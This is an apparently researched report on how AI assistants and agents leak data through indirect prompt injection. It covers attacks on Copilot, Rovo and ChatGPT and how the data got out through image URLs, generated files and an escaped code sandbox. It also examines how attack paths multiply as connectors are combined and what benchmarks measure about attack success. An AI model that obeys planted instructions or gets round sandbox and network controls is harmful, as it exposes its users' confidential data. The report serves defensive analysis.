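A read-only tool doesn't create, change or delete anything in the service it connects to, but it can still leak data through the requests the model writes. If an assistant searches the web for a company's name and the price its user plans to offer for it, the search provider receives the price. Fetching a page is riskier still, because an attacker can use planted text to direct the request to a server of their choice. In ShadowLeak, Deep Research sent out an employee's details just by opening a page.

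OpenAI describes a check called Safe Url, which is meant to detect when a request would pass information from the conversation to a third party. In Deep Research, it covers both searches and page visits, which OpenAI treats as possible ways for data to leave. When the check detects such a request, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to try another way.

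The risk of data leaving through a connector's query depends on who receives the query. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page about a restricted setting for ChatGPT, recommends against even read actions in apps that an administrator does not trust. It describes data as less likely to leave through read actions in trusted apps than through write actions. For example, a search of a company's Jira tickets sends the query to Atlassian, where an outside attacker normally can't see it, but a search tool from a malicious developer sends the query straight to the attacker. Knowing that a tool is read-only is enough to rule out damage to records, but not to determine where its queries go.

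### ReLeak

On 3 December 2026, Cato AI Labs disclosed three zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak, which the same team found when it was called Aim Labs.

Each attack began as EchoLeak had, with one unread email that Copilot retrieved when the employee asked an ordinary work question. Copilot then collected confidential information that the employee had permission to read. According to Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, Microsoft's protections against injected instructions failed to block any of the three attacks. They differed in how the data got out:

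- An image address. Copilot put the data in the address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically, and Microsoft's search engine, Bing, passed the data to the attacker's server.
- A generated file. Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file with the data inside a link, and saved it to the company's online storage. Microsoft's own software later processed the file in the background and followed the link.
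- The code sandbox. Copilot can write and run Python programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain whatever the code does. The researchers defeated its network restrictions, and a program sent the data directly to an outside server.

The generated file would have been especially hard for an employer to notice. Antipov reports that in tests the data left one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the file. The request came from Microsoft's servers, so it did not pass through the employee's browser or the company's network.

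The sandbox result contradicted Microsoft's security documentation for the feature, which states that the virtual machines running the code "don't allow any inbound or outbound traffic", partly to prevent data theft. The same feature is available to agents that customers build with two other Microsoft tools, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected those agents.

Cato reported the three flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August 2026, and Microsoft fixed them on its own servers over the following months.

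| Exit | Identifier | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Code sandbox | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September 2026 |
| Generated file | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November 2026 |
| Image address | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November 2026 |

The sandbox flaw was fixed within 50 days of Cato's report, but data could still leave through images for at least 87 days. Microsoft raised its severity score for the sandbox flaw from 7.4 to 8.6 out of 10. Scores for the other two flaws were not yet public in early December.

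Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks when it published. This is less reassuring than Microsoft's confirmation that EchoLeak affected no customers, because an outside research team would not normally see an attack on someone else's Copilot.

Cato's researchers also used AI agents to write test scenarios, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next round of tests. If agents can do much of this work, both attackers and researchers can look for ways to get data out with less effort.

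### Whether each new ability adds an exit

Faisal concludes from ReLeak that every new ability gives data another way out of an assistant. Two of the three exits, generated files and code, fit this conclusion because EchoLeak had used neither. The image exit is an old ability that still let data out after a repair, since EchoLeak had already used an image address to send data out in 2025.

In the other two cases, too, the new ability alone did not create the exit. Writing a Word file sends nothing to an outsider, and the data escaped only because a separate program followed the link in the file. Running code would not have added an exit if the sandbox had been as isolated as Microsoft's documentation described. An ability adds an exit if it leads some program to contact an address that planted text can influence, or if it puts data where an outsider can read it.

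OpenAI designed Lockdown Mode to reduce data theft through prompt injection, and it leaves memory, file uploads and image generation switched on. Memory can prolong an attack, as Radware showed with ZombieAgent, but the attacker still needs another way to get the stolen data out.

Published attacks also make leaks from new abilities look more common than they are, because researchers rarely list the abilities they tested without success. ReLeak is good evidence that new abilities can add exits quickly and that the vendor may not know about them, but it can't show that every new ability does this. A company reviewing a new feature has to find out which other programs will handle the assistant's output, and the generated-file attack suggests that even the vendor can miss one.

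### Atlassian Rovo and the web search setting

In August 2026, PromptArmor described an attack on Rovo, Atlassian's assistant, that worked even when an organisation had turned off web search. In the demonstration, a user uploaded a file containing planted text and asked Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Without asking for approval, Rovo gathered tickets and Confluence documents, added their contents to a URL on the attacker's server and opened it. A user who reopened the chat later would have seen the suggested ticket changes but no trace of the theft.

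PromptArmor calls the attack zero-click, although the user in the demonstration uploaded the file, which PromptArmor describes as quite common. It says the planted text could also arrive in a support ticket or through a connector, and that the attack could expose anything Rovo can read through its connectors.

Switching off "web search" for the whole organisation stopped Rovo from searching the web but did not remove the tool that opens search results. An administrator could reasonably have assumed that this stopped Rovo from contacting outside websites. Rovo also displayed images whose addresses appeared in its answers, and PromptArmor identified this as a second way for data to leave.

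PromptArmor told Atlassian about the flaws on 23 May. Atlassian assigned a case number two days later but did not answer two follow-up messages. The attack still worked when PromptArmor published its findings on 5 August. The Hacker News (2026) found no confirmation of a later fix and notes that the finding about the web search setting comes from PromptArmor alone.

Two days after PromptArmor's report, the security company Varonis disclosed RovoBlast, a separate flaw that also let company data out through Rovo's browsing. The attack began when the victim clicked a link, and Atlassian has fixed the flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*.

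### SearchLeak and CoSnitch

Varonis also found two Copilot attacks in which the victim clicked a link containing the attacker's instructions. These were not indirect prompt injection, because Copilot did not retrieve the instructions from an email or document. But the stolen data left through channels that an attacker can also use by planting instructions in retrieved text.

*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes an attack on the business version of Copilot that could expose emails, meeting details and company files. The attack put the data in an image address and sent it out through Bing. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by the time the report appeared in June. Cato reported the ReLeak flaws that summer, and one of them also sent data out through Bing but, unlike SearchLeak, didn't require a click.

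Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes an attack that leaked data from connected accounts such as Gmail when the personal version of Copilot fetched a web page. Varonis reported it in December 2025, and Microsoft released the fixes on 18 August 2026. Varonis has seen no sign that criminals used it. One part of the attack did involve retrieved content, since a malicious web page could alter Copilot's saved memory when a user asked for a summary of the page.

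### Blocking images and filtering output

The simplest way to stop data from leaving through images is never to load outside images automatically. The assistant then can't show a product photo or a picture from a news article, and many vendors check images instead. Willison (2023) welcomed OpenAI's first such check, in which ChatGPT's interface checked whether an image was safe before displaying it. Six months later, GitHub stopped its Copilot Chat from showing images from untrusted domains. Willison (2024) listed ChatGPT and four other products, including Google Bard and Amazon Q, that had previously had the same problem.

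The problem was already well known when it reappeared in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025 and in Rovo in 2026. Developers have to build the protection again for each new assistant, which may display its answers in several places.

An output filter also has to act before the browser loads anything. Assistants usually display an answer while the model is still producing it, so Taler recommends cleaning the text as it appears on the screen. An image request takes a fraction of a second, and removing the image afterwards does not recover the data.

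Blocking the output in one program may not prevent a leak. PromptArmor describes a tool for checking customers' identities that flagged a malicious image and did not show it to the user. If the tool keeps the blocked answer in a log, the program that displays the log must block the image too. Similarly, Slack lets an app turn off link previews for the messages it posts, but the app's developer has to know that the setting matters.

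### Why allowed domains keep failing

A list of allowed addresses is stricter than a filter that looks for suspicious ones, because it blocks every address not on the list. These lists usually name whole domains, such as bing.com, and the browser or assistant may then contact any address within them. Attackers have repeatedly found ways to send stolen data out through an allowed domain.

Lists of allowed sites can fail for several reasons. Salesforce's list included a domain whose registration had expired, so a stranger could have bought it. Microsoft still owned Bing, but one of Bing's features fetches images from other websites on request. The browser's rule allowed the request to Bing and did not cover the requests Bing's servers then made. OpenAI also cites redirects, because a link to a well-known site can immediately forward the visitor elsewhere.

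In all these cases, the list identifies a domain, but safety depends on who controls that domain and what its servers do with a request. A large company's domain may host hundreds of services, and any of them may later gain a feature that contacts other sites. Taler advises treating every allowed domain that fetches user-supplied URLs as a possible route out for stolen data. Security teams can do this for ten domains, but it is much harder for a thousand.

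OpenAI cautions that shorter, stricter lists produce frequent warnings about legitimate sites, which can train people to click through them without thinking.

OpenAI therefore checks the exact address against a public index, as in its December 2025 fix for ZombieAgent. A crawler with no access to users' conversations or accounts builds the index, so an address in it is unlikely to contain a user's secrets. The address of a news article would pass, but the same address with a customer's name added to the end would not. If an address fails the check, ChatGPT looks for another source or shows the user a warning.

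This is a better test because it bears directly on whether the address could contain stolen data. It also works on domains that OpenAI has never assessed. But it protects only the features that use it. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on a security blog, warns that some OpenAI developers may not know about the check and may build features without it. Rovo had this kind of gap, because the web search setting covered one tool but not a neighbouring one.

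### Cutting network access

A stronger approach is to block the assistant's software from making outside requests, whatever the model produces. InfoQ (2026) reports that Microsoft's sandboxes for agents block outgoing traffic by default and allow connections only to listed hosts. The University of Cambridge similarly advises its developers to start by allowing common development services, then add the domains each project needs. Both still depend on lists of domains and have the weaknesses of such lists, but a project that needs six domains has far fewer places to send stolen data than a general web browser.

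OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which is unrelated to GitHub's mode of the same name, goes further. It lets ChatGPT read only stored copies of web pages, so OpenAI can promise that browsing sends no live requests outside its network. Search results can be out of date or missing. The mode also turns off Deep Research and agent mode, and it may stop ChatGPT from showing images. OpenAI recommends it for people who handle sensitive data and says most users don't need it.

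Lockdown Mode doesn't stop planted text from reaching the model or distorting an answer. Data can also still leave through connected apps. On personal accounts, the mode blocks live access and write actions that conflict with its protections, but in workspaces managed by an organisation, administrators decide which apps stay on. OpenAI advises administrators not to allow write actions, even in trusted apps, unless they can confirm that an attacker won't see the result. The mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

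ReLeak is a reason to test network isolation rather than rely on a vendor's description. Microsoft's documentation described the sandbox as having no outside traffic, but Cato's researchers sent data out of it.

Even a perfectly isolated support assistant could leak data through its ticket replies, because it has to answer customers. Protecting against this requires either controlling which data may go into a reply or giving the assistant less data and fewer tools.

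## How attack paths multiply when connectors are combined

Companies usually approve connectors one at a time, but combining two connectors can be dangerous even if each is tolerable by itself. PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications* gives the example of a connector that lets an assistant read a company's internal Confluence wiki. If only employees can edit the wiki, and the assistant has no other connector or web access, it reads sensitive pages but no text written by outsiders, and it cannot send data out.

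The other connector lets the assistant read and reply to customers' Zendesk tickets. This one is riskier, because a malicious ticket could make the assistant reveal another customer's ticket. A company might still accept that risk if the tickets contain little more than complaints about late parcels.

When the Zendesk and wiki connectors are both on, a customer can file a ticket containing instructions that make the assistant look up a confidential wiki page and post it as a reply. Separate reviews would probably miss this, because the attack needs both untrusted text from Zendesk and confidential pages from the wiki, and each review would cover only one.

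### Counting the paths

PromptArmor assesses connectors by three roles based on Willison's lethal trifecta: source of untrusted text, source of sensitive data and exit. A different connector can fill each role, so an assistant with U sources of untrusted text, S sources of sensitive data and X exits has this many attack paths:

U × S × X

Suppose a company starts with a read-only wiki and adds four more connectors in turn.

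| Connector added | Untrusted text | Sensitive data | Exit | U × S × X | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal wiki | None | Internal pages | None | 0 × 1 × 0 | 0 |
| Tickets with replies | Customers' messages | Customer records | Replies | 1 × 2 × 1 | 2 |
| Email | Incoming mail | The mailbox | Outgoing mail | 2 × 3 × 2 | 12 |
| Web search | Web pages | None | Queries and page requests | 3 × 3 × 3 | 27 |
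| Shared drive | Files from outsiders | Company documents | Sharing links | 4 × 4 × 4 | 64 |

The shared drive adds 37 paths, more than the other four connectors combined. Only 3 of the 64 paths stay within a single connector (tickets, email or the drive), so a company that reviewed each connector separately could find at most those 3. Another 31 paths involve two connectors, and 30 involve three.

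The number of paths a connector adds also depends on which connectors are already in place. The wiki adds none when it is connected first. If the company had connected the other four first, it would have had 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 paths, and the wiki would have added 16 more. An approval from last year may therefore be out of date even if the connector has not changed.

The wiki has zero attack paths only when the assistant has nothing else switched on. PromptArmor points out that most AI applications come with abilities that already fill one or two of the roles in an attack path. Built-in web search brings in untrusted text and provides a way to send data out, so connecting the wiki to an assistant that can search the web creates one path. The count also rises above zero if guests can edit the wiki.

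PromptArmor's audit of nine common connectors, for services such as email, calendars, chat and code hosting, lists all three roles for each one. If n connectors each fill all three roles, they create n³ paths, so nine create 729 and a tenth would add 271 more. ChatGPT's directory nearly doubled in six weeks in 2026, giving companies many more connectors to choose from.

### What the count leaves out

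Many of the 64 paths share an exit, and closing that exit removes them all, so an assistant with 64 paths is not 64 times as dangerous as an assistant with one. Turning off replies removes both paths when the assistant has only the wiki and the ticket connector, and 16 of the 64 when it has all five connectors.

The table also omits exits that belong to the assistant rather than to a connector. If the assistant's chat window loads images from outside websites, the company has a fifth exit and 80 paths. Blocking those images removes all 16 added paths at once, which brings the total back to 64.

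Paths also share defences. Suppose each of the 64 had a 1% chance of working in a given year. If they were independent, the chance that at least one would work would be 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 47%. If they all depended on the same weakness and worked or failed together, it would still be 1%. The chance for a real assistant is somewhere in between, because one model reads all the untrusted text but the exits have different controls.

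Some paths are also more likely to leak data than others. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured this without an attacker. They gave agents ordinary office tasks on eight connected MCP servers, put fake passwords and keys in the data, and recorded where these ended up. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 carried them across a boundary between systems or locations in 0% to 74.4% of runs, depending on the type of path. Leaks were concentrated in tasks that moved data out of a web browser. Across five models, the type of path predicted leaks better than the choice of model. These leaks were accidental, so the rates for attacks may differ, but simply counting the paths would treat them all as equal.

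The order in which the assistant reads its sources can also matter. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) placed the same kind of planted text in the result of one of the first five tool calls. GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, acted on the text in 12 of 20 trials when it came with the first result, 4 of 20 with the second, 2 of 20 with the third, and none with the fourth or fifth. Twenty trials per position is a small sample, and a newer model might behave differently.

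The formula covers only theft, not attacks that delete or alter records. The count is most useful as a checklist, because it shows which combinations nobody has reviewed and which exits the most paths depend on.

### Pynt's figures for 281 servers

The best-known figures on combined connectors come from Pynt (2025), a company that sells API security software. It put the "exploitation risk" at 9% for a single MCP server, 36% for two, more than 50% for three and more than 70% for five. Its blog gives 52% for three servers and 92% for ten.

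In *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs*, Pynt's chief security scientist, Golan Yosef, examined popular servers for sensitive capabilities, such as working with files, running code or calling a cloud service, and for input from untrusted sources, such as email or web pages. Pynt reports that 72% of the servers had a sensitive capability, 13% accepted untrusted input and 9% combined the two.

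*MCP Poses Security Risks*, a news article about the research, notes that Yosef did not disclose how he calculated the risk for several servers. The published shares make it possible to test an obvious candidate, which is the chance that n servers picked at random include at least one with untrusted input and at least one with a sensitive capability. One server with both traits is enough. The chance is

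1 − aⁿ − bⁿ + cⁿ

where a is the share of servers without untrusted input, b is the share without a sensitive capability, and c is the share with neither. The formula starts from certainty and subtracts the sets that lack each trait. Sets that lack both have then been subtracted twice, so it adds them back once.

Pynt's wording implies that the 72% and the 13% both include the 9% of servers with both traits. That makes a = 0.87, b = 0.28 and c = 0.24, and the results match Pynt's only for a single server. If the three shares are instead separate groups, 72% of servers have only a sensitive capability, 13% have only untrusted input and 9% have both. In total, 81% have a sensitive capability and 22% accept untrusted input, so a = 0.78, b = 0.19 and c = 0.06. With these values, the formula reproduces every published figure.

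| Servers | Published figure | Shares as separate groups | Shares as Pynt words them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 36% | 36% | 22% |
| 3 | 52% | 52% | 33% |
| 5 | 71% | 71% | 50% |
| 10 | 92% | 92% | 75% |

Since all five match, Pynt very likely used this calculation or an equivalent one. Either its announcement described the groups imprecisely, or the calculation counted the 9% twice. If the announcement's wording is right, the figures for three and ten servers should be 33% and 75%.

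The 92% is the share of random ten-server sets that contain both traits. It is not the chance that an attacker will exploit such a set, because the calculation leaves out the attacker, the model and the user. An attacker would still have to get planted text in front of the assistant, the model would have to follow it, and any approval step would have to fail. Pynt demonstrated attacks on some real combinations, including one in which an email led an agent to run code, but did not show that 92% of sets are exploitable.

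In October 2025, VentureBeat reported that ten MCP plugins create "a 92% probability of exploitation" and that the threat "compounds exponentially" with each addition. The first claim misreads Pynt's figure, although Pynt invited the mistake by using the phrase "exploitation risk". Its report page uses the more careful label "high-risk". The claim of exponential growth contradicts Pynt's numbers, in which the second server adds 27 percentage points, the third adds 16, and the last five together add only 21.

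The random draw is also a poor model of how companies choose connectors. Sensitive capabilities are so common in Pynt's sample that whether a set of servers has both traits depends almost entirely on whether any of them accepts untrusted input. With three servers, the chance that at least one accepts it is 53%, and the chance that both traits are present is 52%. A company that connects its email has untrusted input from the start, so Pynt's percentages understate how soon it will have both traits.

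### Two scans of public servers

Two larger studies examined what public MCP servers can do. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) collected 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools and looked for tools that could fill any of the three roles in an attack path. A language model and human reviewers first flagged 5,666 tools from their descriptions. The researchers then ran the flagged tools to see whether they worked as described, which left 1,062 tools on 370 servers, or 27.2% of the servers collected.

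Of these servers, 128 could bring in outside text, 155 could read private data and 96 could send data out. Only two could do all three. The true numbers may be higher, because about 30% of the servers needed outside accounts that were hard to obtain, and others did not run reliably. Even so, the results differ sharply from those for PromptArmor's nine connectors. Many public servers do one small job, whereas a connector for a mailbox or a customer database does many.

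With all three roles required, the random-draw calculation on these counts gives about 1% for three servers and 21% for ten, compared with Pynt's 52% and 92%. Zhao and colleagues required a separate exit and evidence that each tool worked, while Pynt required neither, and the samples also differed. The gap is so large that a percentage for ten servers is hard to interpret without the definition behind it.

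The 1,360 servers allow about 1.9 million combinations with one server in each role (128 × 155 × 96). Zhao and colleagues tested ten combinations of popular tools ten times each in the coding assistant Cursor, which was set to run without asking for approval. Nine combinations leaked private data, in one to eight of their ten attempts. Overall, 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The one combination that never leaked data included a web scraper, a work-planning board and a music catalogue. Zhao and colleagues concluded that a model is less likely to link loosely related tools.

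The choice of model made an even larger difference. The researchers tested one combination with three versions of the planted text in several applications, using the same attack path every time. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each resisted all 75 attempts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in 53 of 75 and DeepSeek-R1 in 45 of 60. An attacker who kept adapting the text might have done better against the two models that resisted.

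*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, November 2026) describes the larger scan, which analysed the code of 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools, collected between April and July 2025. The scan produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws. About 31% of these involved a chain of tools, in which one tool creates something that makes a later tool dangerous.

Most of the reports remain unconfirmed. Zha and colleagues sampled 100 servers, for which the software had produced 150 reports, and tried to reproduce each report in an isolated test environment.

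| Type of report | All servers | Sample of 100 servers | Confirmed in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tool | 18,701 | 130 | 105 |
| Chain of tools | 8,422 | 20 | 19 |
| Total | 27,123 | 150 | 124 |

The 19 confirmed chains came from nine servers. When the researchers ran only the last tool in each chain, none of the effects occurred, which is good evidence that the combination mattered. In one case, tools for browsing and uploading files could together send a file from the user's computer to an attacker's website. The maintainers first considered the report out of scope, but about two weeks later they changed how the server handled uploads.

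The sample's 83% confirmation rate can't be applied to all 27,123 reports, because servers with at least 50 tools produced 31% of the chain reports in the full scan but none of those in the sample. The analysts also called the tools themselves, so a confirmed report means that the tools can cause the harm but doesn't show that planted text would cause a model to use them that way.

Zha and colleagues showed that combining tools within a single server can be dangerous, but they did not measure what happens when a company combines connectors. To find chains, their software checks every ordered pair of tools on a server. When Dropbox's connector grew from 8 tools to 24 in 2026, the number of such pairs rose from 56 to 552, although the number of connectors stayed the same.

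### Planted text in several places

The path count assumes that all the planted text comes from one source. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classifies prompt injections along nine dimensions, including whether an attacker spreads the planted text over several inputs. Each part may look harmless alone and become an attack only when the assistant has read them all. A filter that checks each email, ticket or web page separately may find nothing to block. Detecting the attack may require linking text across sources and remembering earlier parts of the conversation.

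The number of combinations rises again if an attacker can use two sources together. Four sources of untrusted text can form six pairs, so an attacker who can use either one source or two has ten options instead of four. In the example with five connectors, that makes 10 × 4 × 4 = 160 combinations instead of 64. Few attackers will be able to write to every pair, but someone who can both email a company and file a ticket with it can write to one of them.

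### Whether more connectors make attacks succeed more often

Adding connectors creates more attack paths, but it may not make any given attack more likely to work. To test this, researchers would need to change only the number of other connectors while keeping the model, the user's request, the planted text, the target data and the route by which the data leaves the same. No published experiment appears to have done this.

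*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) is the closest study to this topic. It tested agents with up to five MCP servers, one of which the attacker controlled.

| Servers | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% |
| 2 | 58.4% |
| 3 | 67.1% |
| 5 | 78.3% |

The steady rise is suggestive, but the results do not include the number of trials per row or the names of the added servers. An added server may have mattered because of a useful tool it offered rather than because it enlarged the set. The study also used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An attacker who controls a server can also do more than an outsider who can only submit a ticket.

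Maloyan and Namiot also measured what happened when they stopped data from passing between servers. The attack success rate fell from 61.3% to 8.7%, partly because the attacks were designed to spread from one server to another. But the agents completed only 61.8% of their tasks, compared with 94.2% before, because much ordinary work also depends on combining servers.

Extra connectors might let planted text trigger more tools, or their descriptions might fill the context window and make the model less likely to act on any one passage. A cleaner experiment would add connectors unrelated to the attack in some runs and connectors that could help it in others, to separate the effect of a longer tool list from the effect of a new attack path.

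## How often planted instructions are tried and how often they work

The number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate. A thousand attempts at 0.5% produce about five successes, and so do ten attempts at 50%. Most research measures the success rate. Attempts are harder to count because outsiders can't search a company's mailboxes and ticket queues for planted text. The best counts therefore come from the public web.

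### What scans of the web found

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 planted instructions on 11,700 pages, about one page in 100,000. Most of the instructions came from a few recurring templates. Some were meant to disrupt AI systems or improve someone's reputation, and others to protect a site's content or detect bots. About 70% were in parts of the page that a browser does not display.

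The researchers also ran 5,200 tests on 13 models. Smaller models followed the planted instructions up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text, and less often when the page kept its structure.

These figures suggest that casual browsing carries little risk. An assistant that opened 200 random pages a day would come across planted instructions about once every 500 days. At 8% compliance, it would follow one about every 17 years, and many of those instructions would be harmless. But assistants don't choose pages at random, and an attacker who wants a particular company's data can send the company instructions in an email or a ticket.

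In April 2026, Google published the results of a scan for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that collects two to three billion pages a month. Google used software to search for known phrases, its Gemini model to flag text that looked out of place, and people to check the results. Many early matches were articles about prompt injection. Most of the genuine cases were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, promotion of a business or attempts to keep AI agents away. A small number were crude attempts to steal data or delete files, and Google concluded that most of these came from individuals running experiments or playing pranks.

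The number of pages Google classed as malicious grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't give the number of pages, so the increase could be a handful or thousands. The archive it used also leaves out most social media. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint also published evidence of such attacks that same week.

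Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, gives a more alarming account. Unit 42 is the research group of Palo Alto Networks, which sells products that detect these attacks. Unit 42 found web pages with planted text meant to trigger payments, leak information, destroy data or promote a phishing site. One page advertised "military glasses" at a fake discount and hid text meant to make an AI ad reviewer approve the scam.

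Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such planted text fooled an ad reviewer in actual use. It had little information about which attacks worked, so it graded them by what the attacker wanted. Google and Unit 42 may therefore both be right, since an attacker can have serious aims and still write text that fails.

### Tools for sale and confirmed crimes

By August 2026, criminals were selling tools for indirect prompt injection. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) describes a report by the security company Proofpoint on subscriptions that started at about $150 a month and included generators for malicious emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages. Proofpoint also saw someone testing a PDF meant to make an agent find and send spreadsheets.

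Proofpoint had not seen widespread exploitation, and several of the methods were still experimental. The price of the tools shows that sellers expect customers, but it is not evidence that the tools work. If the tools do work, attackers will no longer need the skills of the researchers who found EchoLeak or attacked Gemini through calendar invitations.

EchoLeak, ShadowLeak, GeminiJack and ReLeak were demonstrations by researchers, and the published accounts report no thefts by criminals using them. The phishing emails that Barracuda found in October 2026 were real attempts, but finding them does not show that any assistant obeyed them. The attack on Cline is the closest to a confirmed case, though the role of planted text in it is unproven.

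The lack of confirmed thefts is only moderately reassuring, because victims may not notice an attack like ShadowLeak. The companies that run the assistants are better able to look for past attacks, as Microsoft did after EchoLeak.

### INFUSE

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on long tasks such as fixing bugs, setting up software and writing documentation. The agent worked in an isolated environment and could run any shell command, one step at a time. A typical task allowed 30 steps.

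The researchers wrote 56 attacks that aimed to steal data, alter data, gain privileges, disable safeguards or install malicious software. They planted each attack in material that the agent might read while working, such as a file or the output of a command. They ran each attack once for every combination of model and compatible task, for a total of 26,220 runs without any added defence.

On average, attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs according to a language model that read each run's record, and in 15.4% according to programs that looked for concrete traces, such as altered credentials. The higher figure also includes runs in which the agent adopted the attacker's aim but did not achieve it.

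| Model | Success, judged by a model | Success, by concrete traces |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41.9% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.8% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 11.4% |

The judge missed 24 of the 60 runs that human reviewers considered compromised. The reviewers checked 219 runs in total, a sample weighted towards disputed cases. Sonnet 4.6's 3.2% is also misleading, because many of its runs hit a spending limit and stopped early. Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating it as evidence of robustness.

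GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as a necessary part of the task. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so a user who checked only that would usually have noticed nothing wrong. No model explicitly refused in more than 1% of runs.

The software around the model also affects the result. Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 previously successful combinations in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, and only 102 (22.4%) succeeded again. Some of that drop may be due to chance, because a set chosen for past success will include some lucky ones.

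### The public competition

INFUSE used attacks written in advance. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week competition, with prizes totalling $40,000, in which people could keep revising their attacks. The security company Gray Swan ran it with AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models.

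The 41 scenarios covered office and household tools, coding, and operating a computer through its screen. In each one, the participant controlled a single piece of outside text, such as an email or a comment in a file. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and gave the user a final answer that concealed it. Participants could try repeatedly before submitting an attack for judging.

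The participants' attacks succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. The rate for individual models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models did comparatively well, co-wrote the paper, but the models appeared to participants under random names.

These rates depend heavily on how the researchers counted. Participants submitted a quarter of their attempts for judging, and the rest counted as failures. Of the submitted attacks, 12.8% succeeded. Attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 1.3% of the time here and 8.4% in INFUSE, so a model's rate in one test is weak evidence of how it would do in another.

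Dziemian and colleagues call their figures an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability in a single turn, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, while a real attacker usually has to guess both. But the rates are averages over all participants, and a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. One family of 63 nearly identical texts worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. An attacker who has such a text can expect to do much better than the average participant.

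More capable models were not reliably safer. In the competition, a model's score on a science test was only weakly linked to its resistance to attack, and the link was not statistically significant. INFUSE found a similarly weak link between resistance and scores on a test of general knowledge. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability.

### Whether some kinds of source are more dangerous

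INFUSE's software records which of 12 kinds of material the agent was reading, including files, configuration settings, logs and error messages. But the paper reports success rates by model, task and type of harm, not by kind of source. A company choosing connectors therefore can't use these results to tell whether a model is more likely to obey instructions planted in an email than in a ticket or a wiki page.

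Success rates varied widely by task, with attacks succeeding in 4.6% of runs on an image-processing task and 51.6% on a technical-writing task. One security task had a rate of 49.1%, so a focus on security did not make a task safe. In five tasks with high rates, the user's request told the agent to read material in its environment, and the planted text looked plausible there. Nguyen and colleagues did not examine a matching set of low-rate tasks, so these features may be common in low-rate tasks too.

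In the competition, attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts on agents that used tools such as email, 3.13% on agents that operated a screen and 2.51% on coding agents. The scenarios also differed in the harmful action and the wording of the task, so the type of source may not explain the difference in rates. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios looked more like the models' safety training.

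Khodayari and colleagues found that models followed planted instructions less often when a web page kept its structure. None of these studies reports a test that puts the same planted text in an email, a ticket and a wiki page while keeping everything else the same. Until someone runs that test, it is better to judge a source's danger by who can write to it than by its type.

### System cards

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the document. The card also reports that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray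 Swan prompt injection benchmark.

According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, the card for Claude Fable 5 gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding, with 200 attempts per scenario. The rate for Opus 4.8 was 2.09%.

An attack success rate of 0.41% could be the share of scenarios that an attacker eventually breaks with 200 attempts, in which case the model is very robust. It could also be the chance that any one attempt works, which would give an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts a 56% chance of at least one success. A reader needs to know which rate a developer is reporting before comparing it with another developer's.

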